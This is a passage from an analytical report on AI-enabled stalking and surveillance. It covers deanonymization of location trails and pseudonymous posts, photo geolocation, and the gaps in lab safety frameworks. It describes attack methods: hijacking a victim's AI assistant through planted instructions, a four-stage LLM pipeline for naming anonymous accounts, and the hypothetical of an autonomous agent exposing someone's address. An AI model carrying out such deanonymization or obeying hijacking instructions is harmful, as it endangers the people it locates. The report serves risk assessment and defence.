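The order of the steps can change. The activists who sent messages to abortion clinic visitors started with a place and got the advertising IDs from location data. An extortionist may find compromising records first and only then have a reason to target the person in them. Multiplying the probabilities still works if each one takes account of the steps before it in the new order, but the result covers only one route. If an attacker has several routes, the overall chance of success is the sum of the chances for each route, minus the overlap. Two brokers who copy the same register may therefore give the attacker no better chance than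 one.

These numbers cannot be taken from the stalking surveys, which record what victims experienced and do not track offenders from one step to the next. The chain is more useful for seeing how much AI could change. A stalker who already has a 90% chance of locating his victim gains little from a perfect search tool, which would raise the total probability by at most a ninth if the other steps stayed the same. Such stalkers must be common, since most victims know their stalker. A stranger who starts with a nickname and a 5% chance of identifying the person behind it could gain much more.

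### Five scenarios and the access they need

The table applies the chain to five kinds of actor and lists what each would still need, assuming they have a motive.

| | Stalker with a chatbot | Security service with operator records | Criminal who hijacks an assistant | Insider at a data company | AI agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | A name, nickname or photo, then an address or routine | Mobile-operator records of which masts served which phones | Whatever the assistant can read, such as a calendar, messages or shared locations | The company's own location records | Whatever its task and accounts expose, plus the open web |
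| **Tools** | A chatbot, preferably with web search | Software to search and compare the records | A way to get instructions to the victim's assistant | The company's search software | Web search, email, perhaps the ability to run code |
| **Accounts** | An ordinary account, or none with an open-weight model | Legal power over the operator, or secret access to its systems | The victim's own, through delegated access | A staff login | Those that its user or developer gave it, or that it can open |
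| **Money** | Nothing to a few hundred dollars | A standing budget for staff and computers | Little | None | None for free sources; permission to pay for others |
| **Physical means** | Transport and perhaps a weapon; none for threats by message | Officers who can follow or arrest someone | None for extortion; someone to go there for a burglary | None if the insider sells or leaks the data | None for threats or exposure; otherwise a person or machine that acts for it |
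| **What AI can supply** | Searching, comparing and writing | The work of many analysts | Reading and sorting, and the way into the accounts | Faster analysis | The work and the decision to do it |

AI can do work in every column. It can provide access only to what someone has already connected it to, and it can provide the means of harm only when a message or a leaked record is enough to cause that harm.

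The insider gains least from a chatbot, because an employee with a login can usually type in a phone's identifier and see where it has been. The obstacle is the employer, who can record each search and question unusual ones. The stalker gains somewhat more, because a chatbot can do some of the work that a broker's staff did for Boyer's killer. The chatbot's developer may refuse to help, unless the stalker uses an open-weight model.

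A security service with legal power over an operator can already get the operator's records without AI, but it gets far more than its officers can read, so it has to choose a few hundred people to watch. If AI reads the records instead, the size of the service's staff no longer limits how many people it can watch. Courts and legislators can still stop it in countries where they have the power to do so and know what the service is doing. Uren warns that a foreign service without legal power over the operator may buy advertising data instead.

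The hijacked assistant differs from the others because the AI belongs to the victim. It already has a login, so the criminal does not need to steal a password or pay a broker. It can also read through the victim's data for the criminal. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the emails of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, the model found material that could be used for blackmail, including an executive's affair with another employee. Carlini and colleagues did not look for locations, but finding them in an inbox full of hotel bookings and delivery notices would be easier than detecting an affair. In May 2025 they thought some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but expected that to change as models became cheaper.

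An AI agent acting on its own is the only case in which the motive also comes from the system. Experiments are needed to test whether models have any propensity to act this way, but a user or developer can already check an agent's access in its settings. An agent that can search the web and send email has enough access to expose someone's address. To have that person attacked, it would need to persuade or pay somebody, or control a machine near the victim, and other people could notice any of these steps.

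### A worked example of uplift

Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with AI than with the other means available to them. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI companies use a similar idea when they decide how much risk to accept. These companies consider only marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technology.

Take someone who wants to put names to anonymous online accounts and has $10,000 to spend. The example rests on these assumptions:

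- A human investigator needs ten hours for each account. This is an illustrative figure.
- The investigator charges $50 an hour, also an illustrative figure.
- An AI agent costs $4 for each account, the top of the $1 to $4 range that Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*.
- Both methods always find the right person, which is certainly false.

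The investigator costs $500 per person, so $10,000 covers 20 people. At $4 each it covers 2,500, which is 125 times as many.

That ratio applies to one step of the attack. The attacker still has to do something to each person, and the result depends heavily on what that costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a threatening message costs one cent and a visit in person costs $500 in travel and time.

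| What the $10,000 has to pay for | People reached with an investigator | People reached with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name only | 20 | 2,500 | 125 |
| A name and a threatening message | About 20 | About 2,490 | About 125 |
| A name and a visit in person | 10 | 19 | About 2 |

AI removes almost all of an extortionist's costs, but only half the costs of someone who intends to go to each victim's home. A stalker obsessed with one woman on the list of 2,500 names saves $496.

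The assumption of perfect success also ignores wrong identifications. In the main test by Lermen and colleagues, the agent named about 67% of its targets correctly and 7% wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. At those rates, 2,500 attempts would produce about 1,670 correct names and 185 incorrect ones. The correct share would probably be lower against people who were trying to hide, because the test profiles were easier than most. An attacker who didn't check the names would threaten many of the wrong people, while paying for checks would narrow the cost gap with the investigator.

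The comparison also depends on what the attacker already knows. Someone who has a name and wants an address can buy a cheap people-search record, and has no reason to pay $4 for an AI agent. AI has an advantage when the attacker has only a nickname, because nobody sells a cheap list that matches nicknames to names. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their agent used, so the gain is mainly in cost.

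The price comparison understates the uplift in one respect because it leaves out stalkers who could not or would not hire an investigator. Many investigators would turn down an obvious stalker, and many stalkers would be afraid to ask. AI may let these people try for the first time. However, 2,500 suspicious requests to one AI company are easier to spot than 20 orders spread among several investigators, provided that the company is looking for them.

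### Do the laboratories' safety frameworks cover this?

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues compared the frameworks of 12 developers as they stood in early 2026. None of the 12 had a category for locating or tracking individuals.

OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic's covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and automated AI research, with cyber operations under assessment. Google's added harmful manipulation and misalignment. Meta's covered only weapons and cyberattacks, while Amazon's and Microsoft's also covered AI that carries out AI research or acts with advanced autonomy. Cohere and xAI had broad headings for malicious use that might include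 stalking, but the examples under them were malware, child sexual exploitation and weapons. Bengio and colleagues name unlawful surveillance as one of the prominent risks that these frameworks emphasise less. Their report is also narrower in scope than its 2025 edition, which treated privacy as a separate subject.

The frameworks omit this because they mostly concern severe harm on a large scale, and harm to one stalking victim, however bad, does not meet that standard. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar test. Stix and colleagues explain that a systemic risk under the code must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Their own classification of AI failures has a bottom category, "deviation", for events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, and they do not count these as loss of control. If an agent sent a woman's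 new address to her violent ex-husband, that would presumably be classed as deviation, because one email is a small event by national security standards.

Outside these frameworks, companies commonly publish rules on acceptable use and often close accounts they find are being used for crime. These measures are probably better suited than a framework for deciding whether a model is safe to release to dealing with a single stalker, but they mostly apply once the model is in use. A framework can commit a company to measure a dangerous ability before release and to add safeguards if the result is bad. If the framework has no category for tracking people, the company may still run such a test, but the framework doesn't specifically require it.

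These documents usually include a risk because of its scale, so leaving out a single stalker is defensible. It is harder to justify leaving out someone who can identify the people behind thousands of anonymous accounts for $10,000, or a government that can use software to read every citizen's phone records. Nvidia's framework already includes unlawful discrimination at scale, so the company could add unlawful tracking at scale without changing the kind of document it is.

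## How can AI put a name to an anonymous trail?

Re-identification means linking unnamed records to a named person. An attacker might start with the movements of an unnamed phone or the posts of someone who writes under a nickname. Years before ChatGPT appeared, researchers had shown that a phone's location trail is much less anonymous than sellers of such data suggest.

### How few points single out one trail

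A trail is unique if nobody else in the dataset was in the same places at the same times. To measure this, researchers pick a few random points from each person's trail and calculate the share of people whose points, taken together, match no one else's trail. They call this share the dataset's unicity.

De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, analysed 15 months of mobile-operator records covering 1.5 million people. The records showed only which mast each phone was using and the time to the hour, but four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people. According to MIT News' *How hard is it to 'de-anonymize' cellphone data?*, the hardest trail to separate from the others took 11. A few social media posts might place a person near a particular mast, to within an hour, on four occasions in a year, which is usually enough to pick out that person's whole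 trail.

Blurring the data seems an obvious defence, but it works slowly. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls approximately as the one-tenth power of the resolution. If the data become r times coarser, then roughly:

share unique afterwards = share unique before × r^(−1/10)

If the data are made ten times as coarse, the share of people who are unique falls to 79% of its previous value, so 95% becomes about 75%. Halving the share would take data about 1,000 times as coarse. This rule is only a rough guide. MIT News reports that half the people would still be unique if the records gave the time only to within 15 hours, or the place only to within 15 neighbouring masts, while the rule predicts about 72% for one of those changes and 55% for both together. Even on the lower figure, half the people could still be singled out from data far too coarse to show what street they were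 on.

A dataset of 1.5 million people is small by the standards of the trade, and a larger one might contain more people who share the same four points. El Emam and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the effect of size in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. With three known points, 98% of people were unique in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million, so the tenfold increase made little difference.

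Farzanehfar and colleagues needed a statistical model for datasets larger than their own, which covered a million people. The model estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They also calculated a lower bound that relies on fewer assumptions, which is only 22% with four points but 87% with five. El Emam's method assumes that everyone who is not unique has exactly one match. When they used it on a sample of 200,000 to predict the share of people in their full dataset who were unique given two known points, it gave 30%, while the true figure was about 70%. This is a convincing reply to El Emam, but the 93% is still a model's estimate, and de Montjoye worked on both studies.

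### A unique trail still has no name

The operator's records in the 2013 study contained a random number for each phone and nothing to connect that number to its owner. Unicity measures how easily someone who already knows a few facts about a person can find that person's trail, so it does not measure how easily someone could name the owner from the trail alone.

A stalker usually knows his victim, so he probably already has the four points. He may know when she was at work, at a friend's wedding or at the dentist. If he got hold of a dataset that included her phone, he could pick out her trail and see where she now spends the night, even if she had moved to get away from him. This would take patience but no AI. A stranger who starts with an unnamed trail has a harder job, because he needs an outside source to find out who lives or works at the places on it.

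Journalists have identified people in free samples of location data. Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo got a sample from an American data broker that contained about 100 million locations from a million devices over two weeks of 2025. According to *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*, an August 2026 report from the Committee to Protect Journalists, he found where a colleague had been and says that he and his colleagues could identify people in the sample. The German reporter Ingo Dachwitz, who had let a weather app use his location, found himself in a similar sample. Another free sample showed the home and habits of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist living in exile in Berlin. People have followed and threatened her there, and she worries that the Egyptian authorities used such data to find her, but nobody has established that they did.

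A person's trail can also expose the people they meet. The reporter Jack Poulson told CPJ that he once met a source from a surveillance company in person. The source stopped talking to him after realising that the company could probably work out from their two phones that they had met.

These cases show that people can put names to trails in bought or free data without a laboratory. They do not show how often such attempts succeed, because the journalists reported the people they identified but not the trails they gave up on.

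### AI agents and the unnamed phone

In 2007, a researcher named Krumm tried to measure how often anonymous location trails could be matched to names, using two weeks of GPS records from 172 drivers. He estimated where each driver lived and looked the address up in a free telephone directory, which gave him the right name for about 5% of them. The technology of the time limited his results. Software that turned coordinates into addresses was poor, and the directory had no entry for 43% of the addresses the drivers themselves had given.

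Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, gave the same problem to AI agents that could search the public web. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each volunteer's real home and any workplace. They added false leisure stops, gaps and errors to make the trails resemble a real broker's file they had examined. The agents worked out the likely home and workplace, looked for people connected with them, and stopped without an answer if the evidence was weak. The agents used no fake profiles and contacted nobody.

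The agents named 19 people and were right about 18 of them. The researchers had searched the web by hand and judged that 25 of the 43 were identifiable, so the agents correctly named 72% of those. They found the right household but not the right person for two of the other seven, which still revealed the surname. They found the right name for another two but rejected it as insufficiently supported. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes, and all 43 ran in a single day. The total cost was about $5.35 per correct name.

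Thees and colleagues compare their 72% with Krumm's 5%, which overstates the agents' improvement. Krumm's figure is a share of everyone in his study, and the equivalent figure for the agents is 18 out of 43, or 42%. That is still a large improvement, but much of it may come from better maps and the amount that people now publish about themselves. The researchers did not test a simpler program or a human investigator on the same trails, so we don't know how much the AI contributed.

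The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The 95% precision is based on only 19 names, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 99%. The agents used Switzerland's national register of buildings to check whether an address was a house or a block of flats, and some countries have no equivalent. People in a public residential register were easier to name than people with little online presence. Real trails may be noisier than the artificial ones, which would make the home harder to find. But they also contain leisure stops, such as a weekly visit to a sports club, which might make the person easier to recognise.

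If the Swiss results held elsewhere, trying to identify the owner of every device in a sample the size of L'Echo's would cost $2.24 million, a large sum even for a police force. But few attackers want to identify everyone. Trying to name the owners of 100 phones that had visited a particular clinic would cost $224 and might produce about 42 correct names. The attacker would need the trail, the public web and an AI agent. Most people could get all of these in an afternoon except the trail.

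### Linking people by what they write

Anonymous writing often mentions jobs, towns, hobbies and family events, even though it gives an attacker no coordinates. Before language models, researchers could match people reliably only when the information was already organized in a table. In the best-known case, Narayanan and Shmatikov took anonymous film ratings released by Netflix and linked them to named reviewers on the film site IMDb.

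Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a version of that attack to see whether AI agents could do it without specialist programming. They took 1,000 Netflix users at a time, gave the agent a few of one person's ratings with errors added, and asked it to pick out that person. With eight ratings, the old method and the agents all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With two, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53.3%, compared with 56.0% or 60.2% for the old method, depending on its settings. So on tidy data, AI mostly saves the attacker from writing the program, and it identifies more people only when the clues are scarce and the model is good at weighing them.

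The gain is much larger when the clues are scattered through ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues, whose cost figures appeared in the example of uplift, split the job into four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads a person's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Search: software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar people get similar numbers. It then finds the closest candidates among thousands or millions.
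3. Reason: a language model compares the shortlisted candidates in detail and picks the best one, or none.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates how confident it is in each match, and the attacker ignores every match below a chosen level.

In their invented example of the reasoning stage, two accounts praise the same actor, rooftop fight and neon lighting. Thousands of people might mention one of these, but few would mention all three.

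Precision and recall measure how well such an attack works. Precision is the share of the names it gives that are correct. Recall is the share of people who could be matched whom it names correctly. An attacker who answers only when very sure gets high precision but low recall, while one who always guesses will usually name more people correctly and many more incorrectly.

To test the four stages, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, from among about 89,000 accounts. These people had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from the forum, so the researchers knew the correct matches. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers before the test. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the 987 accounts, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%, or about one.

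That comparison makes the older method look worse than it is, because the method was built for film ratings and here had to work from a list of 332 professional attributes, such as programming languages and employers. But it also shows what has changed, since a language model can use forum posts that aren't structured like film ratings. Most of the system's matches at this level of precision depended on its reasoning stage, without which it found only 4.4% of the accounts.

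People who write more are also easier to match. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and tried to link them again. At 90% precision, they linked the profiles of 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### Naming people on the open web

Finding a stranger on the internet is closer to what an attacker would do than matching two prepared lists, but it is harder to measure. Lermen and colleagues tested it by giving an AI agent with web search the edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision was 90% (226 of 251) and its recall was 67% (226 of 338). At $1 to $4 a profile, each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6.

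These profiles were easier to identify than most because all 338 people had once linked their forum account to their real name. People who do that are probably less careful about what else they reveal than someone hiding from a violent partner. The agent did worse on two small groups of Reddit users. It named 13 of 25 academics correctly and five wrongly, and it correctly named only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, whose comments were often about software in general.

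Interviews that Anthropic published about how people use AI are a more realistic test, because the company had removed identifying details to protect the participants. From the 125 scientists in the release, Lermen and colleagues chose the 33 who had discussed their past research. By their own judgement, the researchers named 9 correctly and made two apparent mistakes. They had to check each name against the details in the transcript because Anthropic did not publish the true identities.

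Nine out of 33 is 27%, but the 33 were the easiest to find. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 interviews in the release, which also covered creative workers and other professions, and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That is a better guide than 27% to the risk for an ordinary participant, although the two teams used different methods, and the true figure could be higher because some correct matches may have escaped verification.

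Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The best systems named 47% to 48% of these people. They had also introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves, so the rate is again probably too high for the general public. The more worrying result is that an attacker can filter out most of the wrong names with almost no extra effort. Only 18% to 45% of the answers from six of the systems were right, but among the answers those systems marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

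A model can also identify someone when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two sets of records, one with names and one without, to analyse for a harmless purpose. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the correct person in 16 of 20 cases. The researchers made up the records so that exactly one link existed, which is rare in real files. But an employee who asks an AI agent to summarise an anonymous staff survey might learn who wrote what without meaning to.

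### When most people have no match

Everyone in the Hacker News test had an identity for the agent to find. In a real search, many people will have left too little information to be identified, and any name the agent gives for them will be wrong. Precision therefore depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who have a findable match.

Suppose an attacker runs the agent on 10,000 profiles, of which 1,000 have a findable match. If recall is the same as in the test, the agent names 1,000 × 226/338, or about 670 people, correctly. If it also gives wrong names for 25 in every 338 profiles, whether or not they have a match, it produces about 740 wrong names. Precision falls from 90% to 47%, so slightly more than half of the names it gives are wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other base rates.

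| Share of the 10,000 with a findable match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,690 | 740 | 90% |
| 50% | 3,340 | 740 | 82% |
| 10% | 670 | 740 | 47% |
| 1% | 67 | 740 | 8% |

The constant error rate is an assumption that the test could not check, because all 338 people had a match. Lermen and colleagues argue that it should carry over, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary profiles. But when the right person cannot be found, the agent may choose a lookalike that it would have rejected in favor of the real match. In the Swiss study, the agents gave a wrong name for one of the 16 volunteers whom the researchers could not identify by hand. That rate of 6% is close to the 7% assumed here, but 16 people are far too few to confirm the assumption, and the task was different.

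Lermen and colleagues analysed the base rate themselves, with a formula that separates the two kinds of mistake:

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people with a match and R is recall. W is the share of matchable people to whom the attack gives a wrong name, and F is the share of unmatchable people to whom it gives any name. The example above sets both W and F to 25/338. To measure them separately, the researchers split each Reddit user's comment history into an earlier and a later half. They then ran the four-stage system, without its most elaborate form of calibration, on 5,000 people whose later half was among the candidates and 5,000 whose later half was not.

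They found that an attacker could keep precision at 90% and still find at least 9% of the matchable people, even when those people were as rare as one in 10,000. The attacker in the example has lower precision because he accepts every answer. If the Reddit result applied to the same 10,000 profiles, a cautious attacker would get at least 90 right names and about 10 wrong ones. He would lose most of the 670 correct names but avoid nearly all the 740 mistakes.

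Testing on 5,000 unmatchable people is enough to support that result at a base rate of one in ten, but not at one in 10,000. At the lower rate, 90% precision allows only about one wrong name per million people, so the system must have named no one wrongly among the 5,000. But a system that wrongly names one person in 5,000 would also pass such a test without a mistake more than a third of the time. Run on 10 million profiles, that system would give 90 right names and about 2,000 wrong ones. The claim for very rare matches may be correct, but the experiment was too small to show it.

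The precision an attacker needs depends on his plans. A fraudster who sends threats by email can tolerate being wrong about half his targets, but someone who intends to visit a home has more reason to check. An attacker can also find more of his targets when there are fewer candidates. At 90% precision, Lermen and colleagues found 90% of the Hacker News accounts among ten candidates and 55% among 89,000, and they estimated that they would find 45% among a million. A manager who wants to know which of ten employees wrote an anonymous complaint therefore has a much easier task than a stranger searching the whole internet.

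Text and location data can also be combined. Posts that mention a concert or a delayed train may provide the four points that single out a phone's trail, and the trail may then lead to a home address. Neither Thees and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues tried this combination, so its success rate is unknown.

### Can removing details prevent it?

Organisations that publish interviews or messages usually delete names, employers and places first. Wen and Li tested this on a sample of their artificial interviews that at least one system had identified. After software masked the names of people, organisations and places, 85.3% of the sampled interviews were still identifiable by at least one system. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average success rate, although several systems treated the contradictions as transcript errors.

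Rewriting a text to obscure the clues an attacker would search for seems to protect people better. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), a language model rewrote 53 transcripts this way, and attacking agents then identified between zero and seven of them. But the rewriting removes detail that may be the reason for publishing an interview. It also helps only with texts that someone prepares for release. Someone who has posted on a forum under one nickname for ten years cannot easily rewrite posts that other people have already copied.

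Location data are harder to rewrite because the home and workplace that identify a person are also what many buyers want to know. Thees and colleagues recommend releasing such data only with methods that give a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and no longer assuming that nobody will make the effort to identify the people in them.

Developers can tell their models not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, a privacy instruction cut the success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But two of their five best systems used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose users can leave out that instruction.

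## How well can AI tell where a photo was taken?

A photo can reveal where it was taken even when its file contains no coordinates. In 2019, a stalker in Japan worked out a singer's location partly from a reflection in her pupils (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, *Not Where You Think*, 2026). This took patience and close observation. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can now try to locate an ordinary snapshot for less than 20 cents.

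### From a picture to a place

Some older programs divided the Earth into cells and learned to predict which cell a picture came from. Others found the most similar picture in a huge collection with known coordinates and copied its location. A vision-language model doesn't need that collection, because its training on pictures and text has linked, say, a type of road sign with a country and a café's name with a town. It gives a location the same way it answers any other question.

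Different clues help at different scales. Shi and colleagues analysed the clues that Google's Gemini 3 Flash mentioned for photos it had located correctly. When it came within 1 km, it mentioned signs for 69% of the photos, small street fixtures for 66% and building style for 56%. When it got only the rough area right, it mostly mentioned landscape type (80%), plants (75%) and climate (75%).

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that on street scenes an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made its smallest errors when it mentioned a station or bus stop. Its errors tended to be either very small or very large. It placed 49% of the scenes within 1 km, but its average error was 141 km. Zhang and Cheng suspect that the model either recognises one decisive clue or guesses among places that look alike. For example, it might place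 a Spanish colonial building in Mexico City, Lima or Madrid, but hardly ever in a village 200 km from one of them. This explanation is plausible, but the pattern of errors alone cannot show how the model reaches its answers.

The lists of clues are also weak evidence, because they come from the model's own explanations. A model writes explanations the way it writes everything else, by producing likely text, so it can give a sensible reason that had little to do with its answer. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), champion players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating street scenes, wrote 800 explanations of how they had placed 500 scenes. Leading models rivalled the champions at locating the scenes but gave worse reasons. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports correct answers with faulty reasoning. In *From Pixels to Places* (2025), the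 models' descriptions of a scene accounted for at most 17% of the variation in their errors, and some correct answers may have depended on shortcuts such as a recognisable logo.

A better test is to change the picture and check whether the answer changes. *Object-Level Explanations for Image Geolocation Models* (2026) does this by deleting and inserting parts of images, but it tests a program that only chooses among three countries. Shi and colleagues used software to erase the revealing clues from their photos, and the share that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km fell from 17% to 11%. The clues clearly mattered, but almost two-thirds of the precise answers remained, so either the software missed some clues or the model was using others that nobody had listed.

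High accuracy scores can also be misleading. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 98% of the test images in a popular street-view collection came from photographers whose other images were in the training data. Specialised programs had partly learned to recognise the photographer's camera and habits instead of the place. When no photographer's images appeared in both the training and test data, the top program's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73% to 47%, and two general models that had never used that training data ranked first and second. Earlier rankings had therefore made ordinary chatbots look less dangerous than specialised tools.

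### What each distance gives an attacker

Evaluations usually report how many photos a model places within a few fixed distances of the right spot. Researchers call 1 km "street level", but a circle with that radius covers a neighbourhood. The scores below are from Jiang and colleagues' test of two recent models on 4,536 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The resident counts assume a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre.

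| Within | What the circle covers | What it gives someone who means harm | Gemini-3.8-Flash | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | A house | A door to knock on | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 100 m | Part of a street, about 160 residents | A place to wait | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| 1 km | A neighbourhood, about 16,000 residents | Local shops, schools and stations to watch | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| 25 km | A city and its suburbs | The city someone has moved to | 41.0% | 29.0% |
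| 200 km | A region | A smaller area to search | 54.9% | 40.3% |
| 750 km | Often a whole country | The country someone has fled to | 70.3% | 56.3% |

A stranger with one photo would therefore rarely be able to find someone's home address using these models. Someone who knows the victim may need only a rough location. If a violent man learns only that his ex-wife has moved to Leeds, he may be able to guess where she would look for work, or pick her out from a data broker's list of people with the same name. However, a photo shows only where someone was when they took it, so it reveals their home only if they took it there.

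Jiang and colleagues required the models to answer for every photo. If an attacker did the same with Gemini-3.8-Flash, about three in four answers would be off by more than 1 km. Flash is Google's faster and cheaper line of models, so the company's best models may well do better.

### How scores depend on the photos

Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of images. Their work was part of PRIV-LOC, a British project that the UK AI Security Institute helped to fund. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, achieved these scores:

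| Images | Distance | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures chosen to resemble social media posts | 1 km | 61% |
| Flickr photos, set of 237 | 1 km | 23.2% |
| Flickr photos, set of about 3,000 | 1 km | 19.1% |
| Street views from around the world | 100 km | 11.6% |

The gap between the first row and the last is wider than it looks, because placing a photo within 100 km is much easier than placing it within 1 km. But the 61% is probably too high for social media in general, since about 85% of the pictures in that set contained writing, such as a shop sign. All 25 models also scored whole percentages on the set, which suggests that the team used only about 100 of its 1,000 pictures. If so, the true figure could be from about 51% to 71%.

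The best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 36% on the same pictures. OpenAI's o4-mini scored only 24%, but that score is a poor measure of its ability. It gave no usable answer for 61% of images on average across the four sets, largely because it refused.

The choice of places probably explains why Zhang and Cheng's result, 49% within 1 km, is so much higher than PRIV-LOC's for street views. Their scenes came from within 10 km of the centres of very populous cities, and their model also saw all four directions at once. PRIV-LOC's street views covered 225 countries and included rural roads. Newer models still do badly on that kind of image. In Jiang and colleagues' test, Gemini-3.8-Flash located 7% of images within 1 km, and even that is probably inflated, because 274 of the 5,000 images had readable coordinates printed on them. If the model read them all correctly, only 74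 of its 348 successes came from other images.

For ordinary photos the results agree better. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 24% of the Flickr photos within 1 km. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, placed 26% of the 525 outdoor photos that Shi and colleagues collected. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 placed 29% of 1,200 photos, many of them showing people. A reasonable estimate is that a good model can place about a quarter of typical outdoor snapshots within 1 km. Shi and colleagues tried to leave out famous landmarks and anything that directly revealed the place, but one of their examples shows a ship marked "Berkeley", so their 26% may be a little high.

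Models are much worse at locating a photo to within a kilometre. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), the best model named the exact street less than 9% of the time. *GeoAgent* (2026), which lets models move around in street scenes, reports a median error of 5 km for Gemini 3.0 Flash, compared with a human reference score of 996 km. GeoGuessr champions would presumably do much better than those humans.

*GeoContext* (2026) found that models also tend to confirm false claims about where a photo was taken. It measures how well they tell the right place from a wrong one, on a scale where 0 means guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 1.95 when the wrong place was farthest from the right one and 0.32 when it was nearest. A judge with no bias towards yes or no would get those scores by being right about 84% and 56% of the time. A stalker who suspects an address could ask a chatbot to check it and get a confident yes,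 even if the right house is several streets away.

### Web search and other tools

Web search mainly improves precision. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini for a location, it placed 7.6% of their photos within 1 km. Web search raised that share to 11%, and combining search with more structured reasoning raised it to 17%. Search alone did not increase the share placed within 25 km, which fell from 39% to 38%.

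In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 more tools, including reverse image search, which finds similar pictures online. On 349 photos that they rated difficult, this agent answered "unknown" 23% of the time, compared with 46% for o3 alone. It named the right city for 11.7% of the photos, up from 9.7%, and the right country for 40.1%, up from 35.5%. It therefore gave about 81 more answers but got only about 16 more countries right. On moderately difficult photos it did slightly worse than o3 alone, perhaps because the search found similar-looking pictures of other places.

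Even the small gains may not carry over to private photos. Most of the test photos came from Flickr, so a reverse image search might find the original page or another picture from the same visit. On newer photos from six Californian cities, the tested models generally named the right city less than 24% of the time, with or without the extra tools.

### Several photos of one life

A person's other photos can help reveal where a picture was taken. Jiang and colleagues matched Flickr photos against a database of photos with known locations. For 568 of them, the closest match was by the same photographer, and copying that match's location was right to within 1 km 78% of the time. When the researchers removed the photographer's other pictures from the database, the figure dropped to 5%. Someone who adds a location to one picture of a favourite café may therefore also reveal where they took the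 others.

An attacker with more photos also has more chances to locate someone. Gemini-3.8-Flash placed 7.5% of the Flickr photos within 100 m of where they were taken. At that rate, the chance of placing at least one of ten photos that closely is 1 − 0.925^10, or about 54%, if the results are independent. The chance is probably lower for ten pictures of the same bare garden, because a model that can't place one of them usually can't place the others. The attacker also has to work out which of the ten answers to believe. They can look for answers that cluster, since correct answers for photos taken near someone's home fall close together, while wrong answers tend to scatter around the world.

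Dated photos carry a further risk, because four known times and places are usually enough to single out one phone's location trail. If a model can place four dated photos to within a kilometre or so, they might provide those times and places. None of the evaluations here tested this.

### GeoSpy

The best-known misuse involves GeoSpy, a specialised tool from the Boston company Graylark Technologies that estimates where a photo was taken. Graylark markets it to police and governments, but it was open to the public for months. In January 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that members of the public had tried to use it to stalk particular women. The company's founder had pushed back against some of these requests, and he closed public access after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

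The report did not establish that anyone had found a woman this way. Closing the tool was sensible, but it protects people less than it once would have, because anyone with an account can now use a general model for similar work. Neither PRIV-LOC nor Jiang and colleagues tested GeoSpy, so their results don't show whether it is more accurate than a chatbot.

### Removing tags and relying on refusals

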